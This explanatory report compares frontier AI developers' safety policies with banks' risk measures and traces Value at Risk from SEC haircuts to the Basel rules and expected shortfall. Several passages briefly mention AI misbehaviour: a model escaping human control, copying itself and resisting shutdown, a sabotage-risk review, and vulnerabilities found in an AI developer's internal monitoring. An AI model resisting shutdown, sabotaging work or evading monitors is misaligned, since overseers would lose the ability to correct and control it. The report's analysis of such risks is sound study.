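# Quantitative risk measures for frontier AI and how firms adopt them

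## Risk measures, limits and the stages by which a firm adopts them

A risk measure is a procedure that turns evidence about possible harm into a number or a graded level. Banks have used such measures since the 1980s to estimate what their traders might lose. The best known is Value at Risk. *Trading with the Devil* (2025), a paper on risk and return in the AI model business, credits it to the bank J.P. Morgan. The measure began as a daily report to managers and later became part of the rules on how much capital banks must hold.

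Developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) took up a similar practice in 2023. They test new models for dangerous abilities and consider the results when deciding whether to train a model further or release it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that tests AI models, dates the first such written policy to September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one, and by December 2025 twelve companies had published one. The policies differ in what they require a company to do after a bad test result, and comparing them with each other or with banks' practices requires some defined terms.

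### Four ways to express a risk

Risk in this field means the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity. A measure has to reduce the two to something a manager can read. Suppose a software company plans to launch a service and will have to compensate its customers whenever the service fails. Its analysts describe the coming year as 100 equally likely outcomes:

| Outcomes out of 100 | Loss in each |
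|---|---|
| 90 | none |
| 6 | $10 million |
| 3 | $40 million |
| 1 | $200 million |

A probability is the share of outcomes that meet a condition. Here, the chance of any loss is 10 per cent, and the chance of a loss above $100 million is 1 per cent. A quantile, such as Value at Risk, is the loss that the company has a chosen probability of not exceeding. At 95 per cent it is $10 million, because 96 of the 100 outcomes cost that much or less and only 90 cost nothing.

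The company's average loss, which weighs each loss by its chance, is $3.8 million across all 100 outcomes. The average across the worst five is $66 million, a measure that banks call expected shortfall. Expected shortfall and the $10 million quantile both describe the worst 5 per cent of the same year, but only expected shortfall changes if the analysts raise the worst outcome from $200 million to $2 billion. It rises to $426 million, while the quantile stays at $10 million.

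A graded level sorts the evidence into named classes. For example, a company might call any service with an expected shortfall above $50 million "high risk". AI developers mostly use grades, but they seldom base them on a table of outcomes. OpenAI's policy on dangerous abilities, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), has two grades. High covers abilities that make existing routes to severe harm significantly more dangerous, and Critical covers abilities that open a kind of route that has no precedent.

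Grades are coarse, but a numerical score can compress uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, as Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*. In the table above, for example, the arithmetic is exact, but the 100 outcomes are the analysts' guess.

### Limits, capital and approval gates

A limit is a value of a risk measure above which a firm must take a set action, usually stopping or reducing what it is doing. Suppose the software company, whose expected shortfall is $66 million, sets a limit of $50 million. If it serves a quarter fewer customers and its losses shrink in proportion, its expected shortfall drops to $49.5 million and the service can run. Limits suit ongoing activities that a firm can scale up or down, such as trading.

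A capital requirement is the minimum amount of its owners' money that a firm must hold to absorb losses. Under a rule that sets this minimum equal to expected shortfall, the company needs $66 million of its owners' money to run the service at full size. With only $50 million, it must raise another $16 million or shrink the service. The $66 million would cover the loss in 99 of the 100 outcomes and fall far short in the remaining one. Capital ensures that the owners can pay for most losses. It reduces risk only indirectly, because owners' money is expensive and needing more of it gives them a reason to take less risk. This works for losses that the firm has to pay for, but it would not have to pay for many of the harms feared from AI.

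An approval gate forbids a step until a condition is met. Here the company may not launch while expected shortfall is above $50 million. Its engineers add an automatic shut-off that caps the worst loss at $100 million, which lowers expected shortfall from $66 million to $46 million, so the launch can go ahead. Risk managers call the $66 million the inherent risk and the $46 million that remains with the safeguards in place the residual risk.

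Gates are the natural rule for AI developers. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) argue in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that much of the danger could stem from a small number of go/no-go decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes such gates, with a safety review required before a model moves from research to use by employees and again before it moves to outside customers. OpenAI also reports there that it held back GPT-6.1 Astra to gain time to meet its safety standards.

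Developers differ in what they do when a model crosses a threshold. Ziosi and colleagues find that some developers' policies call for withholding the model or stopping development, and describe safeguards only in outline. They cite Meta as an example. Anthropic and OpenAI instead require stricter safeguards at each higher level of ability, and development or release can proceed once those safeguards are in place.

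### The harms that AI developers track

Four kinds of harm recur in the companies' policies. The first is cyber attack, where a model finds and exploits software flaws with little human help. The second is biological weapons, where a model might guide a novice through making a known pathogen or help an expert design a new one. The third, automated AI research, is less obviously a harm. The worry is that models will speed up the building of their successors so much that the people checking them can't keep up. The fourth is loss of control, where a model escapes human direction and does damage on its own.

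Of the twelve policies in METR's table, eleven cover biological or chemical weapons, ten cover cyber attack and six cover automated AI research. Only Naver and xAI list loss of control under that name, though Google DeepMind has a category for misalignment, meaning a model pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Loss of control is the hardest of the four risks to quantify, because there is no history of such events from which to estimate a frequency. OpenAI puts a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown in a separate class of risks for further research, with no graded thresholds yet.

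The companies set high thresholds for severe harm. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold is a level of model ability that triggers required safeguards or a stop. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's High level for biology when it gives a person with basic technical training meaningful help towards making a known biological or chemical threat. A risk threshold is a level of estimated harm, stated as likelihood and severity, above which a risk is unacceptable. Older industries have many risk thresholds. Koessler and colleagues cite the American aviation rule that failures which would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulators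 treat a yearly risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000.

Uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from using an AI model, falls between the two. Uplift alone does not determine risk, which also depends on how many people try to cause harm. Suppose, for illustration, that ten groups a year try to build a biological weapon, and that a model raises each group's chance of success from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. The uplift is 2 in 1,000 per attempt, and the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 0.03 a year, an increase of 0.02. If only two groups try, the same model adds 0.004 a year, a fifth as much. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* that a capability score is an input to an estimate of risk, and that it leaves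 out such things as who the attackers are and how they choose their targets.

Uplift also depends on the baseline the tester compares the model with. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline. According to Ziosi and colleagues, other developers compare a new model with their own previous model or a competitor's. When the baseline moves in this way, each release can add very little uplift while the total risk keeps growing.

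A company's name for a threshold may not match its type. OpenAI used the term "risk thresholds" in its first framework, in 2023, but Koessler and colleagues class them as capability thresholds because the company defined them by what a model can do and gave no likelihood of harm. Nearly all AI thresholds so far are capability thresholds, mainly because developers can test abilities far more reliably than they can estimate harm. There is still disagreement over whether companies should nonetheless base their decisions on estimated harm.

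### Five stages of adoption

The scale below compares firms by how much they use a risk measure in their decisions. It does not come from a regulator or standards body.

| Stage | What has happened | Evidence that a firm has reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Calculated | Staff produce the measure by a written method | A dated result, and a method that others could repeat |
| 2. Reported to management | The result reaches the people who decide | Named recipients and a fixed occasion for the report |
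| 3. Made binding | A set value triggers a set consequence | A rule older than the result, and a case where the firm bore the cost of following it |
| 4. Independently checked | Outsiders to the measure test it | A review by people with access to the underlying data, or a backtest |
| 5. Required from outside | A law or regulator demands the measure | The legal text, and an authority that can punish a breach |

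A firm can skip a stage. A legislature may require a measure that nobody independent has ever checked, for instance.

Firms are easiest to misjudge between the second and third stages, because a company can carefully publish a figure without committing to act if the figure is bad. Publishing a figure on those terms counts only as reporting. Customers, journalists and legislators can use the number to press the company, but the company still decides how to respond, and it decides after seeing the result, when it has a strong incentive to find the risk acceptable. Koessler and colleagues give this as a main reason for setting thresholds in advance.

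The wording of a policy often determines whether a firm must use a risk measure. METR quotes xAI's framework as setting out quantitative thresholds that the company "may utilize", so xAI is not obliged to use them. In 2025, OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" grades below High from its framework because they played no operational role.

Astra, an OpenAI model, is a harder case. On 7 August 2026 the company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber abilities in the model, which it had not yet released. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI paused the work on Astra that did not meet its tightened security requirements. Later that month its largest planned training run was still on hold, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major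 frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) described significant costs and delays to research. OpenAI's 2025 framework already required extra safeguards during development for any model that the company expected to reach Critical, which is good evidence for the third stage. The evidence is weaker because the framework never specified which safeguards would be enough, so OpenAI had to settle the standard while deciding what to pause.

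Once a firm may stop a product because a risk measure is too high, the people who calculate the measure have a reason to make it come out low. This makes the fourth stage, validation, more important after the third stage than before it. In validation, people who did not build a measure and do not profit from its result check it. One form is a backtest, which compares a measure's past predictions with what then happened. Banks can backtest against trading losses every day. No AI catastrophe has happened so far, and such events are too rare for backtesting, so validation there consists mostly of expert review. In March 2026, METR reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6. The same month, a METR staff member reported several new vulnerabilities in Anthropic's internal monitoring systems after attacking them for three weeks. Finding new problems is more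 persuasive evidence of a real check, because a reviewer who always agrees is hard to tell from one who had no access. OpenAI leaves such checks largely to its own discretion, as its internal safety group "may opt" to ask for independent opinion.

Weaker outside requirements let a company choose its own risk thresholds, while stronger ones set the thresholds for it. California's Senate Bill 53 obliges large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework that covers their thresholds for catastrophic risk, but the text that METR reproduces refers to thresholds "used by the large frontier developer", so the company picks the values. In nuclear power, the regulator picks them. *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, by Behrens and Özcan, describes how operators in the United States must show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core stays below 1 in 10,000 per reactor-year, and they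 cannot build or run a plant without a licence from the regulator.

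## Value at Risk: from a daily report to a capital rule

Value at Risk (VaR) is the loss that a firm has a chosen probability of not exceeding over a set period. If a bank's one-day 99 per cent VaR is $2 million, the bank should lose more than $2 million on about one trading day in a hundred. VaR went through all five stages of adoption, but not in the scale's order. American securities firms had to calculate a crude form of it for their regulator from 1980, and only then began to use it to manage their own risks. J.P. Morgan added it to a daily report to managers in 1990. From January 1998, international rules let banks use their own VaR models to work out how much capital they needed against trading losses.

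### Calculating VaR

The simplest method needs two inputs, the value of the portfolio and its volatility. Volatility is the standard deviation of the portfolio's percentage gains and losses, a measure of how widely they scatter around their average. Glasserman (1999), in *Value at Risk (A)*, explains that if the gains and losses follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), VaR is a fixed multiple of the standard deviation. The multiple is about 1.645 for a 95 per cent VaR and 2.326 for a 99 per cent VaR:

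VaR = multiple × volatility × value of the portfolio

A portfolio worth $100 million with a daily volatility of 1 per cent has a one-day 99 per cent VaR of 2.326 × 0.01 × $100 million, or about $2.33 million. For a longer period, the usual shortcut is to multiply by the square root of the number of days. The ten-day VaR is therefore $2.33 million × √10, or about $7.36 million.

The square root appears because independent gains and losses partly cancel. If each day's result is independent of the others, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) over ten days is ten times that of one day, so the standard deviation is √10, or about 3.16, times as large. If bad days tend to follow bad days, the shortcut understates the ten-day risk.

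The assumption of a normal distribution is a weakness too, because large losses are more common in real markets than it implies. Glasserman considers it a reasonable approximation for shares and currencies but unacceptable for options, whose gains and losses are very lopsided. Some banks avoided the assumption by using historical simulation. Chase Manhattan did so, according to its 1998 annual report, as quoted in the RiskMetrics Group's *Risk Management* (1999). The bank applies each past day's price changes to its current portfolio and ranks the results. With 500 past days, the 99 per cent VaR is the loss that only five of the simulated losses exceed.

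### Capital rules for securities firms, 1922 to 1980

The earliest capital rules for trading used fixed percentages and no probabilities. *History of Value-at-Risk* (Holton, 2002) begins with the New York Stock Exchange, which by 1922 required member firms to hold capital equal to 10 per cent of their own investments and of the money that customers owed them. By 1929 the exchange required at least 10 per cent for government and municipal bonds, 30 per cent for other investments that a firm could sell easily, and 100 per cent for everything else.

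The exchange was also responsible for enforcing the rule, and between 1967 and 1970 it failed to do so. Trading volumes grew faster than firms could process the paperwork, share prices then fell, and twelve firms collapsed while another 70 had to merge. The capital rule had been binding on paper for decades, but at the height of the crisis the exchange let some members breach it. Enforcing it could have pushed more firms into liquidation when the exchange's fund for compensating the customers of failed firms was already running out, and Holton finds the exchange's reluctance understandable. Congress responded by making the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator, set minimum standards for all such firms.

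The SEC's 1975 rule used "haircuts", deductions from the value of a firm's investments to allow for losses while the firm sells them. It sorted assets into twelve categories, with haircuts ranging from zero for short-term government debt to 30 per cent for some shares, and higher still for hard-to-sell assets. The percentages apparently came from those that banks already applied to securities they held as collateral.

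In 1980, after interest rates became extremely volatile, the SEC recalculated the haircuts from statistics on past returns. The new haircuts had to cover, with 95 per cent confidence, a firm's potential losses over the 30 days the SEC assumed it would take to liquidate the firm. Holton calls this a rudimentary VaR measure, although the SEC still used the term "haircuts". For the $100 million portfolio above, the 95 per cent VaR over 21 trading days (about 30 calendar days) is $7.5 million. The longer period almost exactly offsets the lower confidence level, so the SEC's standard was about as strict as the ten-day 99 per cent VaR that bank supervisors chose in the 1990s, before they applied a multiplier to it.

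Firms reported these calculations every quarter in a filing known as the FOCUS report. To complete it they had to gather their positions in one place, and they soon found this useful for managing the business. They adapted the SEC's method to track overall risk, decide how much capital each activity needed and support trading limits. In 1985 Stephen Francis of the investment firm Fischer, Francis, Trees & Watts described his firm's version in a letter to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. That version had 27 categories for US Treasury securities alone, and staff calculated it largely by hand. Holton found little other documentation because firms kept these measures to themselves.

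### Adding up different risks

The SEC's haircuts had a limitation that mattered more as firms traded more kinds of asset. A firm could offset some purchases against sales of similar securities, but it got no credit for spreading its money over assets that tend to move separately. The mathematics for giving that credit had existed since 1952, when Harry Markowitz and, three months later, A. D. Roy published methods for choosing investments that took account of how prices move together. For two positions with normally distributed results, the combined VaR is

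combined VaR = √(A² + B² + 2 × ρ × A × B)

where A and B are the separate VaRs and ρ is the correlation, which runs from −1 (the positions always move in opposite directions) to 1 (they always move together). If two trading desks each have a VaR of $3 million, their combined VaR is $6 million when ρ is 1 and $4.24 million when ρ is 0.

Markowitz and Roy wanted to help investors get the best return for a given risk, and neither had capital rules in mind. Markowitz measured risk by the variance of returns. Roy used an upper bound on the probability that the return would fall below a level the investor considered catastrophic. Holton counts both as VaR measures because he uses the term for any measure based on the probabilities of a portfolio's future values. Neither Markowitz nor Roy explained in detail where those probabilities should come from. Roy wrote that investors must estimate them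 from the past, while Markowitz wanted to combine statistics with "the judgment of practical men".

For two decades the calculations required too much computing for everyday use. By the 1980s computing was cheap, data companies were selling historical prices, and banks were trading currencies, options and swaps in markets that had barely existed in 1970. Each desk measured its risk in units that suited its own products. A bank might know how much its oil desk would lose if oil fell by a dollar and how much its currency desk would lose if the yen fell by one per cent, but it could not add the two figures.

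At Bankers Trust, Kenneth Garbade solved this problem for bonds in two papers, in 1986 and 1987. He described each bond by how much its price changed when its yield changed, estimated how the yields of short and long bonds moved together, and calculated VaR for the whole portfolio, including at the 99 per cent level. The second paper also showed how to divide a portfolio's risk among the units that had taken it. Bankers Trust sent the papers only to its institutional clients, as marketing, and they attracted little attention. Holton thinks the papers were years ahead of what most of those clients could use.

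### The 4:15 report and VaR limits

J.P. Morgan built a firm-wide VaR system in the late 1980s. Each day, trading units reported by e-mail how sensitive their positions were to several hundred risk factors, such as interest rates and exchange rates. Central staff combined these sensitivities with a quarterly updated table of how the factors had moved together in the past to calculate a one-day 95 per cent VaR. From 1990 this figure appeared next to the day's profits and losses in a report for the Treasury meeting, held in New York at 4:15 each afternoon. The report then went to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone, with the Treasury group's comments. Accounts differ on the dates. Holton's is closest to the source because it draws on Till Guldimann, who helped design the system and chaired the firm's market risk committee.

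A fixed meeting and a named recipient meet the test for the second stage of adoption. J.P. Morgan also used VaR to set limits, which is a step towards the third. Its traders had previously worked under a cumbersome set of limits on the notional amounts, or face values, of their contracts. Face value is a poor guide to risk, because two derivatives with the same face value can lose very different sums. Suppose one desk holds assets with a daily volatility of 1 per cent and another holds assets with a volatility of 0.1 per cent. Under a notional limit of $100 million, the first desk can run ten times the risk of the second. Under a one-day VaR limit of $2.33 million, the first can hold $100 million and the second $1 billion, and both have the same VaR.

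To set desk limits, managers first choose a VaR limit for the whole firm and then divide it. Suppose they choose $5 million for the two desks described earlier. They could give each desk $2.5 million, which keeps the firm within its limit whatever the correlation but usually leaves part of that limit unused. If they believe the desks' results are unrelated, they could give each desk $3 million, because the combined VaR would be only $4.24 million. But if the correlation turned out to be 0.5, the combined VaR would be $5.2 million, and the firm would be over its limit while both desks were within theirs. Fund managers can apply the same idea to relative VaR, which measures how far a fund might fall behind the index its clients compare it with.

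A desk can also breach a VaR limit without making a trade. If the volatility of the $100 million portfolio doubles, so does its VaR, and the desk must halve its position to get back to $2.33 million. The limit therefore forces the desk to sell when markets become dangerous. This is useful for one bank, but critics argued after the turmoil of 1998 that it may make matters worse if many banks sell at once.

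Setting a limit also means accepting the losses it allows. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks in the United States, reviewed the same turmoil in *Bulletin 1999-2* (1999). It reported that firm-wide VaR calculations worked quite well at several banks, but that executives and directors discovered they had less tolerance for losses than implied by the VaR limits they had approved. Some found that outsiders treated even a loss within the acceptable range as proof of bad risk management.

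### Publication: the Group of Thirty and RiskMetrics

VaR was still a specialists' tool in January 1992, when Gerald Corrigan, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, warned bankers that top management had to understand derivatives as well as traders did. That summer Paul Volcker, who chaired the Group of Thirty, an association of senior financiers, officials and academics, asked Weatherstone to lead a study of how the industry handled derivatives. The study, published in July 1993, made 20 recommendations, including that dealers value their positions at market prices every day, measure market risk with both VaR and stress tests (estimates of the loss in a specified extreme event), and set up a risk management function independent of the traders. It may have been the first publication to use the term "value-at-risk". Until then, people had also used "dollars-at-risk" and "capital-at-risk".

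In a survey for the Group of Thirty the same year, 30 per cent of the 80 derivatives dealers that responded already used VaR to support their market risk limits, and another 10 per cent planned to. Bank capital rules did not yet recognise VaR models, so these firms had no regulatory reward for using them.

By then Guldimann had moved to a job at J.P. Morgan that included an annual research conference for clients. At the 1993 conference he arranged a demonstration of the firm's VaR system, and clients asked to buy or lease it. The bank did not want to become a software company, so Guldimann proposed that it publish the method and data and let software firms write the programs. J.P. Morgan launched this service, RiskMetrics, in October 1994 with advertisements and a tour of several cities.

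*Return to RiskMetrics* (2001), the developers' account, describes the first release as a fifty-page technical document with free volatility and correlation data for about twenty markets. By mid-1998 the document was close to 300 pages and the data covered 33 countries. J.P. Morgan spun off the RiskMetrics group as a separate company that year because clients wanted more help than its risk staff could give. Glasserman dates the free release on the web to May 1995, but the developers and Holton date the launch to October 1994.

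The method was not new. Holton regards RiskMetrics as less sophisticated than Garbade's work, and J.P. Morgan acknowledged from the outset that it did not suit portfolios with options. Its contribution was to make VaR widely known, helped by large losses elsewhere around the same time. In 1994 Orange County in California announced losses that would reach $1.7 billion, and in February 1995 a trader in Singapore lost $1.4 billion and brought down the British bank Barings.

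### The failed talks and the 1996 Basel amendment

International bank supervisors adopted VaR after the firms did. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision consists of officials from central banks and supervisory authorities and meets at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Switzerland. Member countries write its standards, which are not themselves law, into their national rules. Its first capital standard, the 1988 accord, dealt with the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It had no specific requirement for trading losses, although large banks were by then trading heavily.

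In 1991 the committee entered talks with the International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), the equivalent body for securities regulators, about a single rule for banks and securities firms. Three measures were on the table:

- The SEC favoured its own haircuts.
- European regulators favoured a "building-block" method, which has one charge for broad market movements and another for risks peculiar to an issuer. It gave more credit for hedging than the haircuts did but none for diversification.
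- British securities regulators had a formula from portfolio theory. Holton ranks it as the most advanced of the three, and the negotiators soon rejected it as too complicated.

The talks broke down over how much capital firms would have to hold. The SEC calculated that the building-block method might lower the requirement for American securities firms by 70 per cent or more. Richard Breeden, who chaired both the SEC and the joint technical committee, would not accept a cut of that size for the sake of uniformity. The episode shows how hard it is to negotiate over a measure on its technical merits once money depends on it. American securities firms kept the least sophisticated of the three measures, which also required the most capital.

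The Basel Committee went ahead without IOSCO and in April 1993 proposed a building-block rule for banks. Many banks already ran VaR models that allowed for diversification, and they saw the proposal as a step backwards. The committee tested banks' models in 1994. Its April 1995 proposal summarised the lessons and described how examiners and auditors should validate such models. It would let a bank choose between the standard method and its own model. In July 1995, American agencies proposed the same choice for institutions with significant trading activity (*Federal Register*, 1996).

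The committee adopted the rule in January 1996 as an amendment to the 1988 accord. The Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets out the terms for banks that use their own models. They must calculate VaR daily, at 99 per cent, for a price shock equal to ten days of trading and from at least a year of data. For an initial period they could get the ten-day figure for options from a one-day figure with the square-root shortcut. The capital requirement is the higher of two amounts:

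- the previous day's VaR
- three times the average VaR of the preceding 60 business days.

If the $100 million portfolio keeps the same VaR for 60 days, the second amount is 3 × $7.36 million, or about $22.1 million. A further charge covers issuer-specific risks that the model does not capture.

Supervisors had to approve each model, and the bank needed a risk management unit independent of its traders. *Bank Trading Risk and Systemic Risk* (Jorion, 2007) stresses that the bank also had to use the VaR it reported to the supervisor in its own management decisions. This made it harder to keep one model for the regulator and another for the business. A bank that had switched to its own model could not go back to the standard method except in unusual circumstances, so it could not pick whichever method gave the lower figure each year.

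Banks objected most to the multiplier. Some argued that their models were precise enough not to need one. The committee replied that the multiplier was needed to turn a daily estimate into enough capital to absorb losses that build up over a long period of bad markets, and to allow for known weaknesses in the models. Extreme price moves are more common than the normal distribution implies, past volatility can be a bad guide to the future, and end-of-day VaR misses trading within the day. These are good reasons to hold more capital than the VaR, but the committee chose three because it judged that this gave reasonable cover, and did not derive the number from them.

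### Backtesting and the multiplier

Supervisors also used the multiplier to penalise banks for bad models. Every quarter, a bank looks back over the past twelve months (about 250 trading days) and counts the days on which it lost more than its one-day 99 per cent VaR. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce two or three. The test uses one-day figures because a bank's positions change too much over ten days to compare its losses fairly with its VaR. The boundaries and multipliers below come from the Basle Committee on Banking Supervision's *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996), and the last column applies them to the $100 million portfolio.

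| Exceptions in 250 days | Zone | Chance that an accurate model has this many or more | Multiplier | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | green | – | 3.00 | $22.1 million |
| 5 | yellow | 10.8% | 3.40 | $25.0 million |
| 6 | yellow | 4.1% | 3.50 | $25.7 million |
| 7 | yellow | 1.4% | 3.65 | $26.9 million |
| 8 | yellow | 0.4% | 3.75 | $27.6 million |
| 9 | yellow | 0.1% | 3.85 | $28.3 million |
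| 10 or more | red | below 0.1% | 4.00 | $29.4 million |

The increases roughly correct the error that the exceptions suggest. Five exceptions in 250 days mean that VaR covered 98 per cent of days instead of 99. If returns are normally distributed, a 99 per cent VaR is about 1.14 times as large as a 98 per cent one, so a multiplier of 3 would have to rise to about 3.4 to make up the difference.

The committee used three zones because no single cut-off works well. If five exceptions were enough to reject a model, supervisors would reject 10.8 per cent of accurate models. They would also accept 12.8 per cent of models that cover only 97 per cent of days, and nearly 44 per cent of those that cover 98 per cent. In the yellow zone, therefore, the multiplier goes up unless the bank can show that its model is sound, for instance because the exceptions came from an unusual burst of volatility that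 nearly any model would have missed. Putting the burden of proof on the bank matters because its staff know far more about the model than the supervisor does. In the red zone, the increase is meant to be automatic except in extraordinary circumstances, and the bank must start improving its model immediately.

American banks' early VaR figures were too high, even though a binding measure gives banks an incentive to report low ones. Jorion reports a study by Jeremy Berkowitz and James O'Brien of six large banks between January 1998 and March 2000. An accurate model would have produced about five exceptions (days when losses exceeded VaR) at each bank, but only one bank had more than three. At four of the six, average VaR was between 1.6 and 3 times the level that the bank's actual results justified.

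Part of the explanation is technical. Daily profits included fees and other steady income, which hid trading losses, and some banks added up the VaRs of different businesses without allowing for diversification. Another explanation is that these banks had little reason to avoid overstating VaR. They already held more capital than the rules demanded, trading risk accounted for only about 2 per cent of the requirement at large American banks, and a high figure kept supervisors from intervening. The study covers few banks and a short period, but it gives reason not to treat a clean backtest as proof of accuracy. A bank can pass by reporting a VaR so large that its losses almost never exceed it, and the rule had no penalty for having too few exceptions.

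### Why VaR spread

The Basel Committee's survey of annual disclosures by banks and securities firms found that 5 per cent published VaR information in 1993. By 2001, according to Jorion, the share was 98 per cent. Use was already wider than publication in 1993, when the Group of Thirty's survey found 30 per cent of dealers using VaR for limits, though in a different sample of firms. Part of the increase therefore comes from firms starting to publish a number they already had. A 1997 SEC rule also encouraged publication by requiring listed companies to disclose quantitative information about their market risks.

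Firms had adopted VaR before regulators rewarded its use, mainly because it gave them a common unit of risk. A chief executive could compare the bond desk's risk with the currency desk's and add the two together. The RiskMetrics Group describes VaR as a common language for discussing total risk within a firm and with its regulators, shareholders and rating agencies. RiskMetrics then made VaR much cheaper to adopt, since a bank no longer had to collect its own price histories or invent a method. By 2001 the group had distributed about 100,000 printed copies of its technical document, and users were downloading its data more than 6,000 times a month.

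Lower capital requirements came last. Jorion writes that in practice a bank's own model produced a lower requirement than the standard method, and that this led banks generally to adopt VaR. The saving depended on a diversified portfolio. If the $100 million portfolio were all shares, the standard method would charge 8 per cent, or $8 million, for broad market movements, far less than the model's $22.1 million. For a book with the same standard charge, the model would require less capital only if hedging and diversification brought daily volatility below about 0.36 per cent. Large trading banks with offsetting positions in many markets could achieve this, and they were also the banks most able to build a model. But trading risk was such a small part of their total requirement that the saving alone is unlikely to explain the spread of VaR.

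None of these causes requires VaR to be accurate. In *The usefulness of inaccurate models*, Millo and MacKenzie attribute the success of financial risk management in general mainly to its usefulness for communication and organisation, and less to the accuracy of its results. They study the applications that grew out of the Black-Scholes-Merton model, a formula for pricing options, between the late 1960s and the early 1990s.

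There is evidence that the argument also holds for VaR. In 1997 Christopher Marshall and Michael Siegel gave the same portfolios and data to software companies that had all implemented the RiskMetrics method, and asked each for the one-day 95 per cent VaR. The answers should have been identical, but Holton reports that their standard deviation was 1 per cent of the median for simple currency contracts and 21 per cent for interest rate swaps. Banks continued to adopt VaR despite these differences.

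In an earlier study of eight banks, Jorion found that their quarterly VaR figures were useful forecasts of how much their trading results would vary, especially for telling riskier banks from safer ones. The figures were statistically significant predictors of changes over time within a single bank at only four of the eight. A measure with that accuracy can help managers compare desks and divide limits among them, but it is weaker support for a precise capital requirement. By 2001 the developers of RiskMetrics themselves considered a single statistic from a single model inadequate, and had added stress tests and other risk measures to their software.

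## Why banks moved from Value at Risk to expected shortfall

A bank's VaR does not depend on how bad its worst losses are, and it can rise when the bank spreads its money over more investments. Mathematicians had described both defects by 1999. In May 2012 the Basel Committee proposed basing trading capital on expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst cases. In 2025 the European Union set January 2027 as the date for its own switch. In the meantime, two market crises showed that banks' models reacted too slowly when markets became dangerous, a problem that switching to expected shortfall would not fix by itself.

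### Two bonds and four conditions

Suppose a trader sells insurance against a market crash. On 99.1 per cent of days he loses nothing, and on the other 0.9 per cent he loses $100 million. Ignoring premiums, his one-day 99 per cent VaR is zero, so he can sell any amount of this insurance without breaching a VaR limit. Jorion notes that traders could in theory game their limits by accepting a small chance of a very large loss. Expected shortfall over the worst 2.5 per cent of days is $36 million (0.9 × $100 million ÷ 2.5), and it doubles if he doubles his sales.

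A standard example shows how VaR can penalise diversification. Two bonds each have a 4 per cent chance of default, independently of each other, and each default costs the holder 100. One bond alone causes no loss in 96 per cent of cases, so its 95 per cent VaR is 0. The chance that neither bond defaults is 0.96 × 0.96, or 92.16 per cent. This is less than 95 per cent, so the VaR of the pair is 100, the loss if one defaults.

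For expected shortfall at the same level, the worst 5 per cent of outcomes for one bond consist of the 4 per cent in which it defaults and another 1 per cent in which nothing happens:

(4 × 100 + 1 × 0) ÷ 5 = 80

For the pair, both bonds default in 0.16 per cent of cases, and a single default makes up the remaining 4.84 per cent:

(0.16 × 200 + 4.84 × 100) ÷ 5 = 103.2

| Holding | Chance of any loss | 95% VaR | 95% expected shortfall |
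|---|---|---|---|
| 100 in one bond | 4% | 0 | 80 |
| 200 in one bond | 4% | 0 | 160 |
| 100 in each of two bonds | 7.84% | 100 | 103.2 |

A bank with 200 to invest can therefore keep its VaR at 0 by putting everything into one bond. Splitting the money between two bonds cuts the chance of losing all of it from 4 per cent to 0.16 per cent, but VaR rises to 100. Expected shortfall falls from 160 to 103.2.

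Artzner, Delbaen and colleagues (1999), in *Coherent Measures of Risk*, set out four conditions that a sound risk measure should meet, and called measures that meet them coherent:

- If one position always loses at least as much as another, its risk is at least as high.
- Adding a certain loss of $1 million raises the risk by $1 million.
- Doubling a position doubles its risk.
- The risk of two positions together is no more than the sum of their separate risks.

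VaR meets the first three but fails the last, as the bonds show, while expected shortfall meets all four. This failure affects risk limits as well as capital. If a bank gives each of two desks a VaR limit of 50 and each desk buys one of the bonds, both desks report a VaR of 0 while the bank as a whole has a VaR of 100. David Heath, one of the paper's four authors, objected in a talk also titled *Coherent Measures of Risk* that VaR can discourage diversification and does not let a firm allocate risk limits among its activities.

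How often a combined VaR exceeds the sum of the separate VaRs depends on what a bank holds. With normally distributed gains and losses it never does, and Jorion calls the counterexamples "pathological". They are less unusual in lending, where the holder of a bond or a mortgage security usually gets paid and occasionally loses a great deal. Large banks held many such securities in their trading books by 2007.

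### Slow models in the turmoil of 1998

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund that bet that price gaps between similar securities would narrow. The gaps were small, so it borrowed heavily to make the bets worthwhile. At the start of 1998 it held about $125 billion of assets with less than $5 billion of its investors' money, so a 4 per cent fall in the assets' value would have wiped it out. In August Russia defaulted on its domestic debt. Investors rushed into the safest securities, and the gaps widened in many markets at once. By late September the fund had lost most of its capital, and fourteen banks and securities firms put in $3.6 billion to avoid a disorderly collapse.

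The banks' VaR models also performed badly in those months. *How Accurate are Value-at-Risk Models at Commercial Banks?* (Berkowitz and O'Brien, 2001) examined six large American banks that mostly overstated their VaR between 1998 and 2000. Their losses rarely exceeded VaR, but almost all the losses that did came between August and October 1998. The excess losses were also large, averaging about as much as the average VaR itself at two banks and more than three times as much at another.

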